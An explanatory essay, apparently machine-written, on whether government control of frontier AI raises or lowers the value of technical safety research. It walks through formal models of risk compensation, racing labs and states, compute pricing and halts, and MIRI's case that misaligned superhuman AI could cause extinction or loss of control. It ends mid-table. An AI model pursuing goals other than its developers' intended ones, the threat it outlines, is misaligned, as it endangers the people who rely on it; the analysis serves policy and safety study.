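# Whether political control over frontier AI changes the value of technical safety research

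## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, to measure the dangers they pose, or to secure them. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a handful of companies build. Governments have begun to take powers over how those companies build, release and sell their models. Political control means any such power, from requiring companies to report test results to running a state project. ("AI control" is a separate technical field that studies how to get safe work out of a model its operators do not trust.) More political control could make technical safety research more useful, less useful, or useful in a different way, and the answer affects where people and money should go.

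A machine learning researcher has two job offers in a country whose government has just begun to vet new AI models before release. An AI company wants her for its alignment team, which tries to give models the goals the company intends. The government's testing body wants her to write the tests that models must pass. A few years earlier, she would probably have joined the company without much thought. Now she has to consider how much the alignment work still matters if an official can block a bad model anyway, and how much the tests matter if the official is free to ignore them.

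In the United States, the government job is currently at the testing body called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* in November 2026. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money. Its staff is also tiny, so one more good person can make more difference there than on a larger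 staff, provided that somebody acts on her findings.

### Marginal value, substitutes and complements

The researcher wants to know the marginal value of each job, meaning how much one more unit of work, here one more researcher, improves the outcome. This differs from the value of the whole field, because alignment research could be indispensable and its thousandth researcher could still add very little.

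Technical safety research and political control are substitutes if more of one lowers the marginal value of the other, and complements if more of one raises it. Let V(R, C) be how well things go with an amount R of research and an amount C of political control. The marginal value of research is ∂V/∂R, so the two are complements where ∂²V/∂R∂C is positive and substitutes where it is negative.

Political control can lower the value of one kind of safety research and raise the value of another, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and nobody can block it. An alignment researcher who lowers that chance to 19 percent removes one percentage point of risk. Now suppose a regulator tests every model and blocks those that fail, and the tests catch half of the dangerous ones. The risk that a dangerous model is released is then 10 percent without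 her work and 9.5 percent with it, so control has halved the value of her work. If she had instead worked on the tests and raised the catch rate from 50 to 55 percent, she would have cut the risk from 10 percent to 9. Without a regulator, and with a company that ignores bad results, the better tests would have achieved nothing.

In general, the risk is d × (1 − a × t), where d is the chance that the model is dangerous, t is the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, and a is the chance that the regulator acts on a failed test. Alignment work lowers d, and each one-point drop in d reduces the risk by 1 − a × t points, which shrinks as a grows. Test-making raises t, and each one-point rise in t reduces the risk by d × a points, which grows with a. A regulator's authority is therefore a substitute for alignment work and a complement to test-making.

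This leaves out most of what people argue about. A regulator who delays a release also buys time, which alignment research may need more than anything else. A release check doesn't prevent harm from a model used inside the company before release. Developers may respond to better safety methods by taking more risk because each step is safer, which is called risk compensation. And if alignment can't be partly solved, an extra researcher matters only where the total effort is already close to enough. Some of these factors raise the value of research under political control and some lower it, and definitions can't settle which effect is larger.

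### Six kinds of technical safety research

The example already needed two kinds of research. A fuller division has six:

- Alignment research produces training methods that give a model the goals its developers intend.
- Interpretability research produces ways to read a model's internal computations, so that a person can check them without relying on the model's answers.
- Research on evaluations produces structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do.
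- Research on safeguards against misuse produces filters and monitoring that stop a user from getting, say, a working cyberattack out of a model.
- Security research produces defences for the model itself, above all against theft of its weights, the long list of numbers that a copyist would need.
- Verification research produces tools with which an outsider can check that a developer or a state is doing what it claims or has agreed to do.

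Researchers also use the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that support AI governance. The term covers most of the verification work and much of the evaluation work.

Governments rarely want all six in equal measure. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. That creates work for people who build cyber evaluations, but the order does not call for testing whether a model has the goals its developers intended. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as alignment with human values, to AI security, meaning protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.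 The shift is not complete. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum requiring any AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, steerable and controllable, and suppliers probably can't achieve that without some alignment research.

### Forms of political control

Political control varies even more than the research does. From weaker to stronger, its main forms are these:

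1. Reporting duties oblige a developer to tell the government or the public about its models. California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules.
2. Audits send an outsider in to check what the developer says. Illinois will require one every year from 2028.
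3. Pre-release testing gives officials access to a model before customers have it. Trump's order sets up a voluntary version, with access for up to 30 days before the developer passes the model to other trusted partners.
4. Licensing makes release, or even training, depend on permission.
5. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or access abroad, and for AI they apply to chips and to the models themselves.
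6. Procurement pressure is what a government can exert as a customer. The Pentagon clashed in early 2026 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, because the company would not allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons; The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats the quarrel as one over who sets the limits of use.
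7. In a state-run project the government directs the building of frontier models itself. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) works through an American version, aimed at AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area, and arrives at four priorities and seven safety features that such a project would need.

The ranking is rough, because an export control can shut out a foreign buyer completely without restricting the domestic developer, and a big enough customer can sometimes obtain by contract what no regulator could legally require. The boundaries between the categories are also unclear. Trump wrote into his order that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, but the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework that followed in August is voluntary in name only. Outsiders can hardly check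 this. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered.

Much of this needs no new statute. GovAI's *AI Policy Levers* reviews the tools the US government has under existing law, covering each tool's legislative basis, its past uses and the plausibility of applying it to AI.

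Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, built a forecast on the same observation. They expected the US government to pull one policy lever after another as national security worries grew. They thought it unlikely that Washington would fold the leading AI companies into one national effort, a new Manhattan Project, which was a popular picture of the future at the time. Officials would fear that a takeover would lose the country its technological lead. The industry, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, would also be extraordinarily hard to seize, legally and financially, and the government could meet its security aims without going that far. Cheng and Katzke listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from mild to intrusive. Oversight, for example, ranges from monitoring data to placing permanent government liaisons inside the company,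 like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Ownership, from a minority stake to a full buyout, is listed as a last resort. Even in the most drastic of their three illustrative scenarios, set in 2035, the firm that the government buys outright is a biotech startup whose AI can design pathogens.

Two years later, the forecast looks accurate. The Cairo Review describes an American escalation in stages, in which the state first gains visibility into the companies, then sets conditions on what they may release, then draws them into classified and military work. It nationalizes them only if these steps fail or a crisis breaks out. According to the Review, Beijing has even less reason to seize a company, since it can already steer one through model registration, the allocation of computing power and party channels. Some state ownership remains possible, though. In June 2026 Trump showed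 interest in public equity stakes in the leading AI companies, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

The forecast deserves somewhat less weight because the label "soft nationalization" is so broad. Banks and drug companies are subject to inspections and reporting duties, and nobody calls them nationalized. If the label covers everything from a disclosure form to de facto state ownership, hardly anything could refute the theory. The narrower claim that governments take control piecemeal holds up, and that is the useful part for the researcher with two offers. A reporting duty creates demand for evaluations, while a limit on chip exports creates demand for verification tools and perhaps none for alignment. She needs to know which controls her government has adopted, and she can't infer that from the general direction of policy.

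### The two rival claims

The argument that policy can do the job of technical work is roughly as follows. A dangerous model does no harm if it is never built, and a government can forbid one without knowing how to align it. The government does need to monitor large-scale development and enforce a limit, which is hard, but states are used to tasks of this kind. Alignment might take decades, and even if a method works, the least careful developer still has to adopt it. Cautious companies will accept the safety tax, which is the extra money, time or lost performance involved in building a safer system, but reckless companies won't. Without a rule, good research could therefore slow the careful developers down and leave the reckless ones in front. On this view, another alignment researcher adds little once a government can stop a frontier model, and until then she would do more good by helping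 it gain that power.

Those who hold that policy cannot work without technical research argue that officials cannot enforce a ban on releasing dangerous models until someone can tell which models are dangerous, and that an agreement between rival states will not last long if neither can check on the other. *What technical research would be helpful for governance?* adds that demonstrations of real failures in existing systems help to make policymakers take the risk seriously, so some research comes before any control. A government that held every frontier model on its territory but had no method for telling a safe one from an unsafe one could wait, but the pressure to deploy would grow every year, and eventually a leader would decide that the model was probably fine. Political control would have given it lead time, meaning months or years that a developer or country could spend on safety,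 but without research that time would be wasted. On this view, control makes research more valuable because a single official decision replaces many private ones, so it matters more that the decision is right.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. The argument for policy is mostly about alignment research under a government that can impose and sustain a halt. The argument for research relies heavily on evaluations and verification under governments that allow development to continue under conditions. The remaining disagreement is over how long a halt could last and how crudely it could be enforced. If counting chips is enough to enforce a halt, verification keeps its value, but much other safety research loses some of its value. If governments prefer conditions to halts, as they have so far, someone has to measure whether each condition is met.

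Few authors put the question in these words, so a reader has to piece the debate together from four groups of writers. Writers on strategy ask which mix of efforts would avert a catastrophe, but seldom how much one more researcher would add. Economists come closer, but they tend to treat safety as a quantity that a company chooses rather than something people still have to invent. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for instance, a regulator sets a minimum, and a developer then chooses levels of safety and performance. Specialists in measurement study whether tests work, and lawyers study who may demand them.

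As of December 2026, US federal control over frontier models is still mostly voluntary, and bills in Congress that would require audits or pre-release evaluations have not become law. On 3 December the White House met the six companies that have signed its AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they set deadlines of 31 December for an external auditor to monitor model safety and 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for internal controls. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies, but it is unclear what AI policy they will pursue, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

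## What formal models say about regulation and the value of safety research

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how much the value of alignment research depends on how long a halt to frontier development could last.

Let p be the chance that research finds a working alignment method in time, q the chance that developers use the method once it exists, and s the chance that political restraint lasts, so that nobody ever needs the method. If restraint lasts, things go well. If it doesn't, they go well only if the method exists and developers use it. The chance of a safe outcome is therefore

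s + (1 − s)pq

and each percentage point that research adds to p adds (1 − s)q points to the chance of a safe outcome. That product is the marginal value of alignment research in this model. Political control pulls it both ways, because a government that makes developers adopt safety methods raises q, while a government that holds frontier development back raises s.

| Situation | s | q | Marginal value of research, (1 − s)q |
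|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Enforced adoption | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| A halt likely to last | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| A halt likely to lapse | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Enforced adoption roughly doubles the value of safety research, because developers otherwise ignore most of what researchers find. A halt that will probably last cuts the value by half, but one that will probably lapse, for example because a new government drops it, leaves research worth nearly twice as much as with no control. If control raises adoption (q) from 0.3 to 0.7, it lowers the value of research only if the chance that the halt holds (s) exceeds about 0.57 (1 − 0.3/0.7). Someone who expects a halt to make alignment research less valuable must therefore think the halt will probably hold, at least if the same government is good at getting developers to adopt what works. If control raises q only to 0.4,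 the threshold for s drops to 0.25.

In the model so far, findings always reach the people who build the systems. A government that moves frontier work into secure facilities may cut off outside researchers, so let r be the chance that an outsider's finding gets through. The marginal value of an outsider's work is then r(1 − s)q. If r is 0.4, her work is worth about 0.25 under enforced adoption, less than the 0.30 it was worth with no political control and full access. The two values are equal when r is about 0.48. Under enforced adoption, the work of a researcher inside the secure facilities keeps its full value of 0.63.

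The model assumes that an extra researcher adds as much to p under a pause as without one, but a pause gives every researcher more time, not just the extra one. Suppose each researcher has the same small, independent chance of finding the method in any given year. With R researchers and T years, p = 1 − e^(−kRT), where k is smaller for harder problems. One more researcher then raises p by about kT × e^(−kRT). This amount grows with T while p is below about 63 percent and shrinks after that, so a pause makes an extra alignment researcher more useful if the field is far from an answer and less useful if it would probably have found one anyway.

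The model also treats p, q and s as unrelated. In practice, better verification could make a halt last longer, and developers will adopt a cheap method more readily than an expensive one. The model omits risk compensation too, although most of the published models are about it in some form.

### Risk compensation

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses existential risk from AI as its running example, analyzes when this kind of response cancels out safety work. Its model is very simple, with one AI lab and no rivals.

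Outsiders first do an amount S of safety work. The lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The system either causes an existential catastrophe, which the lab values at 0, or is safe, which the lab values at C + k. The constant k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The chance of survival is 1 if the lab deploys nothing, decreases with C, and increases with S. One such function is e^(−C/S), under which a lab that gets twice as much safety work can deploy twice the capability at the same risk.

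The lab chooses capability C to maximise e^(−C/S) × (C + k), where S is the level of safety and k is the value of life without AI, with catastrophe valued at zero. The best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is smaller than k. When the lab deploys, the chance of survival is e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is 1, the lab doesn't deploy when S is 1, and survival is certain. Survival drops to 61 percent when S is 2 and 47 percent when S is 4, and it approaches 37 percent as S grows further. Safety work makes each unit of capability less risky, but the lab responds by deploying so much more capability that catastrophe becomes more likely. This happens even though the lab makes no mistakes and has no competitors. If k is 0, the two effects cancel, and survival stays at 37 percent however much safety work outsiders do. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if the lab considers life without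 AI worse than a catastrophe.

This result, which would seriously weaken the case for safety research, depends on the assumption that the lab can always gain from more capability. The essay's counterexample is the aeroplane. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes, so early safety work increased the number of accidents. Later safety work made flying much safer, because an airline has little to gain from flying recklessly. In the American car-racing series NASCAR, where a little more speed often wins the race, the evidence that drivers offset safety improvements by taking more risk is especially strong. The effect of safety work therefore depends on how much a user could still gain by taking more risk.

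Most of the damage in the example also comes when the lab goes from deploying nothing to deploying something. Survival falls by 39 points when S rises from 1 to 2, but by only about 2 points when S rises from 4 to 5. Frontier companies have been deploying for years, so they are already past the steep part of the curve.

A legal limit on capability would have the same effect in AI as the lack of any reward for recklessness has in aviation. The next table extends the example to several rules, again with k = 1, and shows what one more unit of safety work achieves under each.

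| Rule | Survival with S = 4 | Survival with S = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 47% | 45% |
| Capability at most 3 | 47% | 55% |
| Capability at most 1 | 78% | 82% |
| No deployment | 100% | 100% |
| Survival chance at least 90% | 90% | 90% |

A loose cap on capability turns safety work from slightly harmful to very useful, because the lab can no longer offset the safety gain by building more capable systems. A tighter cap makes the world safer but leaves less for research to improve, and a complete halt leaves nothing. Political control complements safety research at first, then becomes a substitute for it as the control tightens.

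The rule in the last row fixes the acceptable risk instead of the capability. Under this rule, research has no effect on safety, because the lab uses it to raise capability from 0.42 to 0.53 while safety stays at 90 percent. The research can still be worth a lot, since a rule that restricts capability less is easier to keep in force. But a researcher who wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe should care a great deal whether her government limits what companies may build or how much risk they may take.

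The results in *Notes on risk compensation* depend on the lab making its choices after outsiders have done their safety work. If the lab settles its plans first, the outside work keeps its full safety benefit, and reality lies somewhere between. A lab may also misjudge how safe its system is, which can increase, reduce or not change the compensation. The essay doesn't cover crowding out, where the lab does less safety work of its own because others are doing it, and it takes no position on whether compensation is large or small in AI. It offers one arguable example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This technique made AI more reliable and may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

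Competition gives a lab a further reason to trade its safety gains for performance. Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, model the highest performance each company can reach at each level of safety. A company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system if no disaster happens. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, introduces it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. A few years later, the deployed systems are as risky as before. The breakthrough makes each level of performance safer, but the companies move to higher levels to beat each other.

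The exception is a company already at a performance boundary, where any further gain would be prohibitively expensive. It can't trade a safety improvement for more performance, so it keeps the improvement. Oddly, this means small safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary. Companies that care somewhat about safety stop short of it, and a small improvement leads them to increase performance. For these companies, total safety starts to rise only once alignment is cheap enough that they reach the boundary too.

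In this model, a safety improvement can raise total risk, but only if it works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions restrictive and the outcome highly unlikely in practice. It is much safer to predict that compensation will cancel part of a safety improvement's benefit than all of it or more. The group also lists the absence of regulation among the conditions that make emerging technologies more prone to compensation, along with harms that fall on people other than the developer. The point about regulation supports the reading of the table above, in which a limit on capability protects the value of research. However, the model leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement helps researchers push the performance boundary outwards, which would weaken this protection because even companies at the boundary would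 then compensate to some extent.

### Races between states

Governments can be competitors too, and no regulator has authority over them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states that each want to be first to use a powerful technology. Their technical knowledge grows by chance over time, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state either waits to understand the technology better or builds a version of it. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. The more hostile the states are to each other, the more each wants to prevent the other's victory.

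Safety insights again have two effects. They make any given version less dangerous, and they encourage states to deploy versions they would otherwise have held back. Further improvement can raise the total risk until safety reaches a certain level, after which every improvement lowers it. That level is lower when enmity is high, because bitter rivals need little encouragement to deploy the most dangerous version. Better safety therefore changes their behaviour less, but still makes what they deploy less dangerous. States on better terms have been more cautious, so an insight has to be quite effective before it does more good than harm.

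In the model, more enmity never reduces the risk of disaster, so reducing enmity is worthwhile in itself. But when enmity is lower, a modest safety insight is more likely to be wasted or to backfire. A researcher who expects relations between Washington and Beijing to improve therefore has some reason to pursue ambitious work rather than small refinements, or to work on keeping the restraint in place.

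Stafford and colleagues also find that holding a rival back can be dangerous. A laggard cuts corners on safety when enmity is high and it is close enough to catch up, but not when enmity is moderate or it is hopelessly behind. In the dangerous case, the shared risk would fall if the laggard caught up. A control that keeps a hostile country slightly behind could therefore create the most reckless competitor. Safety methods that a laggard can use with little sacrifice would then be especially valuable, although nothing in the model guarantees that it would use the gain to lower risk.

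### The safety tax and the price of compute

A developer's willingness to use a safety method depends on the safety tax. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes that tax in a model of a race and examines how safety changes when a government or a large seller of computing power changes its price.

Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

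performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents α and β are the rates at which safety and performance grow with compute, and θ is the strength of the tradeoff. A high θ means a powerful system is much harder to make safe, so the safety tax is large. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the race, and a disaster harms everyone.

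Suppose a developer doubles both kinds of compute. Performance rises by a factor of 2^β, which lowers safety by a factor of 2^(θβ), while the extra safety compute raises it by a factor of 2^α. The odds of avoiding disaster therefore change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds fall by about 29 percent if θ is 2 and rise by about 19 percent if θ is 0.5. So when the competitors are identical, making compute more expensive raises the chance of a safe outcome if θ is greater than α/β, and lowers it if θ is smaller.

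Technical research can change whether a tax on compute helps. Work that makes safety easier to achieve across all systems raises A, which doesn't change the condition. Work that makes powerful systems no harder to align than weak ones lowers θ. If θ falls below α/β, the tax starts to do harm, because without it developers would have put enough of the cheaper compute into safety. In this model, raising the price of compute therefore makes sense only while alignment research has not solved the problem of scale. A government that adopts this policy should monitor how θ is changing, which is a job for technical researchers.

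Jensen and colleagues also model a government that gives one developer cheaper compute than the rest. If developers suffer from a disaster, a large enough subsidy to one of them can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because a developer with a huge advantage can be careful and still win. But subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more productive or more worried about safety often makes things worse, since it can make the race closer. Where the safety tax is large, helping the more productive developer is usually better than helping the others catch up. For safety researchers, a single dominant developer would mean that a method needs only one adopter, which would raise q for anyone that developer listens to.

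In this model, worrying about safety means believing that it is expensive to achieve. Research showing how hard safety is to achieve could therefore change a developer's choices even if it offers no method for achieving it. That would count in favour of evaluations, though a small change in one company's beliefs might not help much, for the same reason that a small subsidy might not.

The reasoning behind the condition on θ is easy to follow, but the condition is difficult to apply. The model assumes that developers know each other's situation and that compute is the only input, which leaves out talent and data. Jensen and colleagues had good evidence for how performance grows with compute but, as they acknowledge, far less for how safety does.

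### How many companies are racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of competitors affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm in the model divides scarce resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of doom rise.

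Below a critical market size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but above it they race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her own school's news service, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of doom depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can make development safer in markets with few firms, because the firms then have room for both safety and capability. Above the critical size, more resources intensify the race and raise the risk.

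If a cheaper safety method has the same effect as extra resources, which is only a guess, it could reduce risk among three companies and increase it among ten. Merging competitors or limiting entry would then raise the value of technical research, and would be a form of political control that involves no safety test or halt to development. It is unknown whether today's handful of frontier companies is above or below the number at which the effect reverses, and antitrust authorities would probably object to mergers or limits on entry.

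The model also supports cautious public entry in some circumstances, because a government project that puts safety before speed can improve the outcome directly and lead private competitors to be more careful. Such a project would be unusually willing to use alignment research, with a q close to 1. How much outside researchers could contribute would depend on r, and a public project could be more open than a company or far more secretive.

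Credible commitments to go slowly also help, because rivals respond by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this can explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on the race, because a rule that binds everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to sacrifice safety. If so, industry support for restraint may be sincere even where it is self-interested, which is mildly encouraging.

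*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds a range of conditions, which it calls the "suicide region", in which firms invest and deploy as fast as they can at an expected loss. Even an existential risk does not restrain them there, contrary to the logic of nuclear deterrence. Well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment. Verification slows the race during development but makes the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable. This matters for people who build verification tools, because a tool could work well for years and then fail in that final stage, when it is most needed.

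### Research when everyone slows down

The economist Li Gan makes the most direct comparison of safety research with and without political control. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three labs choose what share of their compute to devote to capability research during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab wants the commercial prize for leading and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets the same share for all three labs, chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

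In Gan's model, each month of safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, and each unit of that knowledge cuts the danger at every later stage by 63 percent. Gan calls the amount added per month the "safety yield." The table gives the chance of catastrophe at different yields.

| Safety yield, relative to Gan's baseline | Labs race | Common rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 89.1% | 7.4% |
| 1 | 75.0% | 5.8% |
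| 1.25 | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 59.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 44.0% | 3.5% |

Making safety research 25 percent more productive lowers risk by 8.9 points when labs race and by 0.9 points under the common rule. On this measure, the rule removes about nine-tenths of the value of better research. If the racing labs had kept to their original speed, risk would have fallen to 63 percent. Instead they speed up, raising the research share from 50 to 61 percent of compute, and this risk compensation offsets about a quarter of the gain. At the higher yields, it offsets up to a third.

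A government with a common rule still needs safety research. The rule works by stretching the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and the extra time is useful because safety researchers work throughout. At the baseline research yield, the knowledge gained in 18 months leaves about 21 percent of the danger at the final stage, and the knowledge gained in 69 months leaves about 0.3 percent. So little danger then remains that the last quarter of the research's productivity hardly matters. If the yield were zero, delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down at all, whether racing or under the common rule.

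The rule is also far stricter than anything now expected. It limits labs to spending 0.06 percent of their compute on capability research for almost six years. If the rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the risk is still 47 percent, which leaves much for better safety research to reduce. If only one of the three labs keeps to the 0.06 percent limit, the other two cut their share of compute for capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls only to 57 percent.

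Gan applies the model to the White House's AI accord. The accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model the labs have as much reason to race as before. Its audits could still push labs to do more safety work. When Gan raises the share of compute spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent at every lab, the racing labs increase capability research to 75 percent, using all the compute that used to serve customers. Risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. This is a large improvement, but the same safety share under a common rule gives a risk of 4.1 percent.

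Safety research can also make restraint easier to sustain, an effect that the illustration with s and p left out. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time and observe each other's changes. A safety threshold, which can represent the state of alignment research, advances at speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If that firm goes past it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

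The firms can either race or pace themselves along the threshold. A pattern is stable if neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and which pattern is stable depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. Racing is stable if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α, and pacing is stable if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Between these two values, both are stable, and the firms may get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid.

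Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because it raises the safe speed, so firms give up less by keeping to it. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.9 beyond the threshold, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 when g is 0.5, so the firms might race or pace. If faster safety research raises g to 0.6, the cutoffs fall to 0.4 and 0.8, and racing is no longer stable. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain stable even when safety advances at almost the firms' top speed.

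In Gan's model, better safety research leads labs to go faster, which offsets part of the benefit, while in Fudenberg and Koh's it can lead firms to hold back. The results differ largely because Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period and cannot react to one another, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's acceleration with their own. The prospect of that response can discourage a firm from accelerating. The ability to respond also helps explain why Fudenberg and Koh find that firms do not race when the risk is high enough, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose firms decide once and for all, find that firms race despite an expected loss.

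Mutual restraint of this kind requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag during which a firm can develop a model internally before anyone else finds out. For a middle range of hazards, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, because a firm that cheats for long enough builds a lead that its rival can't erase. They suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in the company could shorten or remove the lag. The value of verification and evaluation research therefore hardly depends on whether anyone solves alignment soon. Such evaluation also doesn't need a regulator, although a government could require firms to give evaluators the access they need.

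### What models without data can show

None of these results is based on observations of how AI developers respond to safety research. Such models can still refute a claim that something always holds, since one consistent counterexample is enough. The one-lab model provides a counterexample to the claim that safety research can only help, and Gan's model provides one to the claim that a government able to slow everyone down needs no safety research. Mathematics alone can't show how often the real world resembles these counterexamples.

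Gan describes his figures as a scenario, not as measurements. The 75 percent risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to spend half of their compute on research, but no strength produces that choice if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. When he starts from a risk of 25 percent instead, the common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but the reduction is 21 percentage points instead of 69.

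Researchers could probably test risk compensation soonest. They could check whether companies released more capable AI models, or released them earlier, after a safety method improved, and whether companies under stricter rules did so less. Studies of drivers could count accidents, but there is no comparable data on AI catastrophes, so researchers would have to rely on lesser incidents and on internal release decisions, which companies rarely publish.

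Even good data on compensation would not show how much the researcher with two job offers adds. In Jensen and colleagues' model, developers use compute to increase safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, safety advances at a fixed speed, and Gan's assigns it a monthly yield. These models can represent one person only as a small change in one of those rates, and nobody knows whether raising the yield by 25 percent would take fifty more researchers or five thousand. The models also treat alignment, interpretability and other kinds of safety research as one, although political control affects them differently. Nor do the models provide an estimate of s, the chance that restraint lasts. That is a judgement about politics, and anyone who thinks that policy can replace technical work has to defend a high value for s.

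## Arguments that policy can replace technical work

People make four arguments for moving people and money from technical work to policy. The best-known advocates of a halt to frontier AI development don't expect governments to agree to one, but they argue that alignment research is so unlikely to succeed in time that even a small chance of a halt is worth more. The other three arguments are that most of the danger arises outside the model, that research without regulation can do harm, and that fewer people work on policy. These arguments partly conflict, so someone who accepts one may have to reject another.

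### Alignment will not be ready in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, turned to policy after years of technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. In 2020, its leaders judged that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. The *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By December of that year, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

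The argument runs as follows:

1. Smarter-than-human AI built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction.
2. Alignment research will not find a remedy before somebody builds such AI, unless governments stop the building.
3. An international halt is unlikely, but it is likelier than a remedy in time.
4. The next person or dollar should therefore go towards a halt.

The first premise is the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI. The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. A separate proposal for an international agreement, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, adds that even successful alignment might not be enough, because one friendly AI does not necessarily stop other people's unfriendly ones.

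The conclusion does not depend on a halt being likely. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a safe outcome was s + (1 − s)pq. Suppose the chance that restraint lasts (s) is 5 percent, the chance that research finds a method in time (p) is 2 percent, and the chance that developers use it (q) is 30 percent. One more percentage point of s adds about 0.99 points to the chance of a safe outcome, while one more point of p adds about 0.29. Someone who could raise s by at least a third as much as p should therefore work on policy. MIRI similarly considers its policy efforts very unlikely to succeed, but thinks everything else it knows of is even less likely to.

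*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda of about 400 research questions, sets out what MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants from governments. It distinguishes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world, from a "Halt", the decision to use that capacity. Governments could build an Off Switch without agreeing on whether they will ever need a Halt. The agenda then rates four possible futures by how risky each one is.

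| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
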